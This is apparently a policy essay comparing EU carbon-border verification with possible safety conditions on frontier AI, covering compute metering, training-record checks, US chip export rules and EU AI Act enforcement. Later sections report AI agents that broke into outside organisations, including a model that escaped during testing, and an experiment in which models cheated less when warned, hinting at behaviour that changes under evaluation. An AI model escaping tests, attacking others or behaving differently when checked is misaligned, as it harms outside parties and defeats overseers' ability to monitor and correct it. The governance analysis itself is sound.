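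A developer could also split a training run across chips rented from several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so hiding one this way isn't yet easy, but the possibility weakens any method that relies on finding a single enormous cluster.

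### Coal, electricity and compute

A verifier at a steel mill has help from chemistry. The carbon in the coal has to go somewhere, and if it burns completely, the amount of carbon dioxide follows from the weight of the atoms:

*carbon dioxide = fuel burned × carbon content × 44 ÷ 12*

Suppose a mill buys 500,000 tonnes of coal that is 80% carbon. Burning it all would release about 1.47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the mill declares only 1 million, it has to show where the rest of the carbon went, perhaps into a stockpile or into gas sold to a power station. The coal supplier has its own sales records, so the mill would need help to falsify the purchase.

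Electricity is the nearest equivalent for a data centre. At the chip speed in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10,000 chips about a year. If each chip draws 400 watts, they use about 35 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. The power company's meter provides a figure that the developer doesn't control. If it shows 70 million, the developer needs to explain the difference.

But the same chips might have been used for something innocent, such as answering customers' questions or simulating the climate, and a verifier can't distinguish these uses from training by reading an electricity meter. Newer chips also perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, so the verifier would need to know which chips were running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study has measured how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

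Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence because they show which chips a customer used and for how long, and the companies have a commercial reason to keep them accurate. But they don't cover developers that own their data centres.

A meter on the chip would solve that problem. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, already counts its own operations, but its designers added the counters for debugging and didn't protect them from a dishonest owner. More secure designs would seal a second processor into the casing to monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. The processor would erase its secret keys if someone broke the seal. By one estimate, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. A programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early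 2035. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so the few companies that now dominate production might no longer be able to put a meter in nearly all of them.

The paper argues that, as with nuclear inspections, the meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. This seems right for a border condition, since a developer could lose access to the market over a broken seal.

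### Tying the model to the run and the tests

Even an exact count of training operations would not show which model they produced. A developer could train a safe model and an unsafe one, then present the safe model's training records with the unsafe model's weights.

To prevent this, the developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a list of the data used in between. An inspector would pick some intervals, repeat the training and check that the results matched the saved copies. The developer would also record a hash of each copy, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing the weights would change the hash, so an inspector could tell if the developer had altered a copy afterwards.

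Repeating a sample would be affordable. Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 60 of them at random. If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%*

For a run that cost $70 million, the check would use about $420,000 of compute. But if the developer falsified a single interval, the inspector would have only a 0.6% chance of choosing it, and even brief fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Random checks would verify the size of a run quite well but could easily miss the part that made the model dangerous. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the last few intervals and choose only the others at random. The method still needs research, including on how to make it secure and efficient.

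Test results need a different kind of record. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see or alter it. The chip can sign a statement of what ran. In principle, that statement could prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, or that the developer didn't train it on a forbidden dataset.

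*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives two reasons for caution. Sealed computing on AI chips doesn't yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require, although Nvidia has indicated it will add this. And researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's earlier version for ordinary processors, sometimes by observing physical side effects of its calculations.

A signed record also doesn't stop a developer from running a test 20 times and submitting the best result. CBAM's limit of one report per plant per year suggests requiring developers to register each test before they run it and to disclose every result.

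### When the model knows about the check

A model may behave differently when it is tested. In Kouremetis's experiment, a warning against cheating cut the overall cheating rate by about three-quarters. Real users seldom include such warnings, so a test that includes one could make a model look safer than it is. The result doesn't prove that the models recognised a test and hid their usual behaviour.

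A mill's managers might also run their furnaces more carefully during a visit, but this wouldn't help them much because the emissions figure depends on a whole year's fuel. For a similar check on a model, a verifier would need records of how it behaved with ordinary customers. Those records belong to the developer and contain the customers' private information.

### Checking what the developer does

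Most safety practices leave only evidence that the developer creates. If a company claims that its safety team spent two weeks reviewing a model and could have stopped its release, an inspector can read the minutes and interview the team, but there is no outside record, such as a factory's coal invoices, to check their account against. Outside evidence exists for only some practices. An independent tester has its own results, a cloud company can confirm that the developer paid for the computing that a test would need, and a company attacked by an escaped agent may have its own logs, though these appear only after something has gone wrong.

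On-site inspection is still worth doing. Inspectors can see who has access to the weights and whether the security matches the description, and they can ask employees questions the company did not prepare for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspection as usable now. It also describes a four-level framework for AI audits, whose top level is designed to detect active deception through short-notice inspections, disassembly of sample chips and continuous monitoring, but its creators consider that level not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore learn a good deal from an honest developer now, but they would be much less likely to catch one that had prepared to deceive them.

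### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Steel mills also have secrets, such as their energy costs and suppliers, which CBAM verifiers must keep confidential. If a mill is in the EU's registry, however, the Commission and national authorities can require the verifier to hand over its working papers within 30 days. An Indian mill may dislike this, but a rival that learned how much coal it uses would still need to build a steelworks to compete with it.

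An AI developer risks far more from an inspection than a factory owner does, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it. An inspector's laptop could become the easiest way to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Repeating part of a training run to verify it would also reveal the data and methods, which a competitor might value more than the weights. The developer's government might refuse to let in inspectors from another country.

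The tester has its own secret, the test items, so one side normally has to trust the other.

A verifier could protect the weights by sending its questions through the API, but the developer would see the questions and could answer them with a safer model than the one it sells. Inspectors could instead work on the developer's premises with machines that never leave the building, but the developer would control the building. A third option, from one proposal for checking training records, is a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would have to hold the weights, at least briefly, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

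Sealed hardware is the most promising answer, because it could run the test on the model without revealing either side's secret to the other. Until it works at the scale of a frontier model, stronger verification will usually mean revealing more secrets, so a government that demands both full access and perfect secrecy will probably get neither.

### What to assume about an unverified model

Some developers will refuse inspection, and others will fail to find an inspector. When emissions are unverified, CBAM applies a default value based on a national average. AI safety has no such average, so a government would more likely presume that an unverified model is high-risk. The EU AI Act already makes a related presumption, that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer.

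For compute, officials could calculate the default from the chip time a developer leaves unaccounted for. Suppose a registry shows that a developer has 20,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, and verified records account for 60% of their time over a year. The other 40% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running all year, enough for about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials could presume that all of it went into one undeclared training run, at eight times the EU's threshold. The developer could reduce the figure by accounting for more of its chips' time, much as a mill can replace a default value with a verified one.

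The other claims have no natural numerical measure. Officials could assume the worst known score for a missing test and treat an unproven safety practice as absent. They would then have to decide separately how to respond. A government might refuse the model, keep it out of sensitive uses such as running a power grid, or charge a fee, which would raise all the problems of setting a price.

Whether it is fair to presume that an unverified model is high-risk depends on how easy it is to get verified. If 20 of 100 models are unsafe and verification is easy, perhaps 70 of the 80 safe models pass, along with 2 of the unsafe ones. That leaves 28 unverified models, of which 18, or 64%, are unsafe. If a shortage of verifiers lets only 16 safe models through, along with the same 2 unsafe ones, 82 models are unverified and only 22% of them are unsafe, barely more than the 20% in the whole group. The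 lack of a certificate is then almost no evidence that a model is unsafe, and the presumption would be wrong about 64 safe models.

The EU has met this problem with steel. If the clean Indian mill can't find a verifier in time, its customer loses the €204,000 saving, while the customer of a mill that emits more than the default loses nothing. The EU reduced this loss by starting with a lower mark-up. Relaxing a presumption about AI would be riskier, because an unverified model might do serious damage, whereas leniency towards steel only leaves some carbon undercharged.

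A strict presumption would burden small developers most. Suppose full verification costs $5 million. A company that expects to sell $2 billion of AI services in a market would spend 0.25% of its sales on verification. One that expects to sell $10 million would spend half its sales, and would probably stay out of the market even if its model were safe. Customers would then have one less product to choose from, and the large company would face less competition. The government could pay for small developers' inspections with taxpayers' money, but that would not solve a shortage of inspectors.

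When a model's weights are published, it is unclear who would pay for verification. The developer may earn nothing from the market and have no reason to invite inspectors. A local company that wants to use the model could pay for safety tests, but it couldn't verify the training run, because only the developer has the records. Its competitors could also download the same model and rely on the test results for free.

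## Attaching safety conditions to exports of advanced chips

A company can download a published model without anyone's permission, but it needs physical chips to run it. American companies design most advanced chips, and US export law also covers many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there rely on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, uses this authority to attach conditions to chip sales. The conditions concern where the chips go and who uses them, and have almost nothing to do with how safely anyone trains a model. A safety condition could still use much of the same export-control system.

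### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips that would have applied worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a US trade law firm, described its aim as giving chips and advanced models to buyers and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". No other US chip rule has used language so close to that of a safety scheme.

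The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the UK could buy chips with few restrictions. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, buyers in some transactions had to certify that they would not move the chips out of this group of countries or rent them to anyone outside it. If an order exceeded 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips were shipped. Most other countries could buy limited quantities, or more if the data centre met security requirements. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier, and BIS would refuse export licences for them by default.

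The safety conditions on chip exports were mostly about security. BIS had already begun in 2024 to pre-approve foreign data centres with high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that American exporters could then ship to these centres under one general authorisation instead of applying for a licence each time.

The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of unpublished model weights if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have looked at the amount of compute and the destination. An untested model could have gone to a trusted company in Japan with few obstacles, but even thorough testing would almost certainly not have secured a licence for export to China.

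No one had to comply with the rule's main provisions. After protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed model weights from the list of controlled technologies.

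### The January 2026 rule for H200 chips

The Trump administration took a different approach to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it should refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 there, a chip one generation older than the company's Blackwell chips. BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

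*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

Nvidia's published specifications imply that an H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros in the data, which the US measure doesn't count. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, well below the ceiling.

Besides limiting chip performance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Exports of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau, and selling more at home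 would raise the limit.

The seller must describe how the Chinese data centre screens its customers and protects the building. The seller must also name the remote users it expects in China, Russia and six other places, and confirm that none of them is a military user. If the data centre rents out the chips, it may not pass on weights trained on them to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give military users or other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These last two conditions restrict who may receive or use models trained on the chips, but neither requires developers to test those models for safety.

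An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and it may test a sample it selects itself. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. These laboratories are the closest US counterpart to CBAM verifiers, but their job is much easier because they can measure a chip's speed directly and compare it with the specification.

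### Why the tariff falls on imports

On 14 January 2026, a day before the new licensing policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on US imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. This seems an unusual way to raise money from sales to China, since the tariff applies to imports rather than exports.

The US cannot tax chip exports, because the Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down even a tax on insurance for exported goods. The ban does not cover import duties.

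TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer would not normally pass through the United States. But BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States after testing there, and still presumes that it should refuse a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. The chip therefore goes to the United States first, where customs collects the duty. The duty on a chip with a declared value of $30,000 is $7,500. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, so one could argue that the tariff is really an export tax.

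The tariff is the same for a careful developer and a reckless one, so it is not a border adjustment for safety. It also shows how hard it would be for the United States to impose one on exports. A charge that rose with a foreign buyer's safety shortfall would be a tax on exports. A fee that only covered the cost of inspections might survive in court, but Congress would have to amend the export-control statute, which forbids BIS from charging for licence applications. Refusing a licence raises neither problem, so for chips, American law favours a minimum standard, as does the economics of catastrophic risk.

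### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. At the time, the issue concerned scientific and business computing, and no company was training anything like a frontier model.

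The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to their subsidiaries. BIS decides applications case by case.

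"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H200s, the calculation is

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips*

A data centre could provide up to 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. This is a small number by the standards of frontier AI. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H200s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about five months to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

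Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that operate as a single unit count together, even if they are far apart. A developer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connect them for one training run. BIS could then argue that the chips had become linked, but each company would know only about its own 700.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

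A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that somebody will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Commerce may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

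### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for checking where advanced chips are after export. The version that a House committee passed in March calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among methods such as location signals and inspections.

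Rehman, who claims no legal experience, argues that the "periodic" inspections in the text should be random, because smugglers who know the date in advance can hide the evidence. This criticism is fair and would apply equally to safety inspections.

The industry's main objection has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

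As of early December 2026, the bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

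### What the conditions measure

| Condition | Source | What officials learn | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's promise not to move or rent out chips | Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Where the chips and their users are | Diversion |
| Licence for model weights | Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Training compute and destination | Security |
| Laboratory test | H200 rule | The chip's speed and memory | Whether the chip is too powerful |
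| Limit of half of US shipments | H200 rule | Processing performance sold in each place | Supply |
| Customer screening | H200 rule | Who uses the chips remotely | Military use and diversion |
| Data-centre licence | November 2026 rule | Compute provided and the customer's home country | Remote access |
| Security mechanism | Chip Security Act (bill) | Where the chip is | Diversion |

Suppose two companies each want to rent 5,000 H200s in Malaysia. One is Chinese, tests its models thoroughly and guards their weights well. The other is American, does no testing and leaves copies of the weights on employees' laptops. A data centre needs a licence to serve the Chinese company, and BIS may refuse to grant one. The American company can get its chips under the exemption, though the exporter has to do some paperwork.

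This fits the purpose of the rules. BIS fears that China's government will use advanced models for weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation, and a hostile army may be more dangerous with a well-tested model than with a shoddy one. But terrorists could also use an advanced model stolen from a careless developer in a friendly country, so BIS could probably justify some safety conditions on the security grounds it already uses.

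### How a safety licence might work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to chips depend on joining a regulatory scheme. A licence for individual developers could build on what BIS already has. No government has adopted the version described below.

The data centre's operator would apply for the chips, because it controls the building and can cut off a customer. Any developer that wanted to use more than a set amount of compute there would file a separate safety declaration directly with the licensing office, so that the operator would not see its secrets. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold would cover many companies that will never train a frontier model. A better starting point might be the Diffusion Rule's 253,000,000 TPP. That equals about 16,000 H200s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks at full speed.

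In its declaration, the developer would list the large training runs it planned and say who could copy the weights. It would also commit to running particular tests before releasing a model or deploying it internally, reporting serious incidents by a set deadline, and accepting inspections. Officials would check each item against a minimum standard, without combining the items into a score. The developer would have to declare a new run before starting it, since plans change much faster than export licences.

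BIS licensing officers know about chips and front companies but can't judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so they would need outside auditors. The independence rules for chip laboratories would work well for these auditors, but the requirement for an American headquarters would not. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to give an American auditor access to its weights, and Washington would not trust a Chinese auditor. Both might accept an auditor from a third country, though it would have to find staff with skills that are scarce even in the United States. Location checks could support the auditor's work by confirming that the chips were still in the declared building.

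Safety conditions are hardest to enforce after delivery, because a chip keeps working even if its owner breaches them. The supplier could reduce this problem by delivering in batches. Suppose a developer orders 20,000 H200s in four batches of 5,000, six months apart, and an auditor finds a serious breach after the second batch. The developer would lose the other half of its order but keep 10,000 chips, which could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

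The government could go further and bar the developer from buying the next generation of chips, or forbid Nvidia from repairing the chips it already has and updating their software. These penalties hurt the developer more as its chips age, so they come too late if the danger is the model it is training now.

A safety condition would work much better on rented chips than on exported ones, because access to rented chips can end the same day. A data centre that rents 10,000 chips to a developer can switch off the developer's account, leaving it with no hardware. The developer may already have copied the weights elsewhere, though, so the operator can only prevent further training runs. The November rule gives Washington legal control over large rentals to Chinese companies for the first time, but if BIS refuses most licences, those companies will have little rented compute to lose.

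Enforcement also has to be quick. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company also supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department was still pursuing the criminal case in November 2026, by which time a developer could have trained several generations of models.

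### How much a buyer would put up with

A developer will accept a safety condition only if complying costs less than getting its compute some other way. Suppose a Chinese developer needs compute that would cost $1 billion on licensed Nvidia chips. The prices of the alternatives below are invented and include the extra trouble and legal risk.

| Alternative | Cost of the same compute | Most that the condition could cost |
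|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad without a licence | $1.1 billion | $100 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | $1.3 billion | $300 million |
| Huawei chips | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

A developer will accept a safety condition on chip exports only if complying costs less than the cheapest way to avoid it. While it can freely rent chips in a foreign data centre, it will do that rather than meet a condition costing $200 million. If the government stops the rentals, the developer will accept the condition, because smuggling costs more. Tracking chips and checking who rents them therefore do more for safety than their stated purpose suggests, because they make developers willing to accept more expensive conditions, though they would not improve anyone's practices on their own.

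Chinese buyers can already turn to smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The estimate suggests that Chinese buyers want these chips badly enough to take such risks, which gives the United States leverage, but also that the United States is failing to keep the chips out, which weakens that leverage.

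Rentals were also a large business. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may return once data centres get licences, so the figure may overstate what American suppliers have permanently lost. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them for customers from data centres abroad. That would move training, the stage a safety inspector most wants to see, to China, where American conditions have the least force.

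### What Huawei can offer instead

Huawei is China's most important domestic alternative to Nvidia. In December 2026, the news site TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training, because answering customers' requests is easier to spread over many separate groups of chips than a frontier training run is. But serving customers takes a great deal of compute, and every Nvidia chip that Huawei's chips free from this work can be used for training.

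Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and this is a bigger problem for it than the quality of its chips. Its best chips use more energy for the same work, but China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate that more easily than the low output. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

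This matters for the usual objection to export conditions, that they drive customers to rivals and help those rivals improve. The objection is strong over five or ten years, because every large Chinese order that Nvidia loses gives Huawei money for research and leads more engineers to learn to write software for its chips. It is weaker in the short run, because Huawei can't fill orders for chips it can't make. The MATCH Act, another bill that Congress may attach to the defence package, is meant to prolong the shortage by restricting the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

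China's government opposes these measures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* when the three bills moved into the defence package in July. A Chinese official has no reason to believe that a safety condition from the same office, on the same licence form, is unrelated to holding China back.

The objection also depends on whether buyers can already get the chips. A new safety requirement would make American chips less attractive to a buyer in Brazil. A Chinese developer can't legally buy Blackwell chips at all, so an offer to sell some in return for inspections would be an improvement, and might win customers back from Huawei. An 18-month ban would rule out that offer. The H200 was a smaller test of conditional sales, and the results so far are not encouraging. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told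 investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

A buyer would also need to believe that complying will get it the chips. The EU has published its carbon schedule up to 2034, and even if lawmakers soften it, a steelmaker can plan around the general direction. The United States, by contrast, announced a worldwide system for chip exports in January 2025, abandoned it in May, opened a route for H200s in January 2026 and tightened the rules on rentals in November. A developer that spent $100 million on better security to qualify for a licence could lose its access a few months later for reasons unrelated to safety, so it would be sensible to spend the money on Huawei chips instead.

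Many of the companies that build frontier models would never need an export licence, because they are American and buy their chips in the United States. A safety condition on exports could put pressure on Chinese developers and on smaller developers elsewhere, but only a domestic law could bind OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems in July.

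## Attaching safety conditions to models and goods made with AI

The EU makes hardly any advanced AI chips, so it has few to withhold, but most developers want to sell to its 450 million people. A condition on access to that market could apply to OpenAI, which doesn't need an export licence for its chips. It would be hard to find a point at which to apply the condition, though. Customs officers can hold a coil of Indian steel at the port of Hamburg, but a model can reach the city as answers from a foreign data centre, as a file, or through a product designed with its help.

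### A model served from abroad

Suppose a shipping company in Hamburg uses a Californian developer's model through an API. The weights stay in a data centre in Iowa and no goods cross a border, but the trade is recorded in the company's account, contract and monthly bills.

The developer can cut off access by closing accounts with European billing addresses and refusing connections from Europe. If it won't, a government could use its power over companies within its reach to forbid cloud companies to resell the model, banks to process the payments, and European businesses to buy access. Large companies would mostly obey, because their auditors would see the payments. But a student could disguise her location, and a reseller in another country could pass on requests for a fee. Internet providers could block the developer's servers, but that might also block other websites on the same servers,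 such as a hospital's.

These leaks are tolerable if the aim is to pressure the developer, since losing 95% of its European revenue would hurt it almost as much as losing all of it. They are much more serious if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, because those people have the most reason to get around a block.

In one respect, API access to a model is easier to control than steel. A government can have the developer cut off access on the day it finds a breach, whereas steel that has cleared customs stays in the country. But cutting off access also hurts customers, so officials will hesitate to do it if, for example, half the ports in Europe use the model to plan their work.

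### Weights that anyone can download

A published model is a file, and its approximate size is

*size = number of weights × bytes per weight*

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. A government could order the developer and hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take the file down, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

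The developer also has little to lose from exclusion from the European market if it gives the weights away and earns nothing there. A developer that publishes its weights but also sells API access is easier to pressure.

Running a large model is easier to control than copying it. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights needs at least eight of them just to hold its weights, and a company serving thousands of customers needs many more. Officials can find the data centres that house those chips and forbid their operators to run an unapproved model for customers. This wouldn't work for a model with eight billion weights, which runs on a good laptop.

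A government could also hold responsible whoever puts the model into a product, much as CBAM charges the importer of a steel coil rather than the mill that made it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take this approach when a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for sale there. The second company takes on the developer's duties, but it may struggle to perform them because it doesn't have the training records.

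### A product that somebody designed or made with AI

A physical good still passes through customs and has an importer whom officials can hold responsible, but they would have no way to tell which goods to stop.

Goods that contain a model are the easiest to check. For example, an inspector can compare the hash of the model file in a warehouse robot with the hashes of approved models. A bicycle frame designed with a model's help contains no trace of the model, and an engineer could have designed the same frame without it. If the bicycle factory used AI only to plan its shifts, the manufacturer might not think to mention it.

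Finished steel doesn't show how much carbon was emitted in making it, but the mill's coal supplier has sales records. If a manufacturer's engineer runs a downloaded model on an office computer, no one outside the company has a record of it, so the importer would have to rely on the manufacturer's word about its use of AI.

The EU AI Act already covers some AI systems that never enter Europe. It applies to foreign providers if organisations in the EU use their systems' output, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That could include a foreign system that draws up designs for a German bicycle maker, but officials would still have to find out that the company had used it.

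### The EU AI Act as a condition on market access

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the closest existing equivalent to a safety condition on a market for models. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. Selling access through an API and publishing the weights both count as offering the model.

All these developers must document how they built the model and give information to companies that build on it. According to OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, they must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts developers of freely licensed open models from much of the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

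The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The stricter duties are to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

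Under the AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the documents, answers the authorities' questions and must give up the role if it believes the developer is breaking the law. Developers of freely licensed open models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Like CBAM's authorised declarant, the representative gives officials someone local to deal with. However, the declarant pays for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, while the foreign developer pays any fine for breaching the AI Act.

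According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with worldwide annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission's strongest power is to shut a model out of the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Withdrawal would work poorly against a model whose weights have been published, though it would work well against one offered through an API.

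The Act sets a minimum standard, not a border adjustment, so a developer can't pay a charge instead of testing its model. It is also less strict than CBAM at the point of entry. CBAM requires an authorised importer for steel above a small yearly amount, whereas a developer can release a model in Europe without approval, and the Commission intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem.

### Enforcement in late 2026

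The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models even before release. Procedural rules adopted in July provide for evaluations through APIs, according to the law firm Sorainen.

The Commission has few people to do this work. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new team at 38 officials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, but 38 still seems few for checking the world's largest AI companies.

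On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. (Mätzler's company acts as a representative for AI developers, so it gains when they take this seriously.)

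In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

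As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. OpenAI has released a new flagship model in the four months since the Commission gained its powers.

The case may depend on an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act goes that far. If the experts are right, the EU's condition applies to what a developer sells but not to much of what it does in testing, even when its agents escape and attack other organisations, as they did over the summer. CBAM, by contrast, covers only production.

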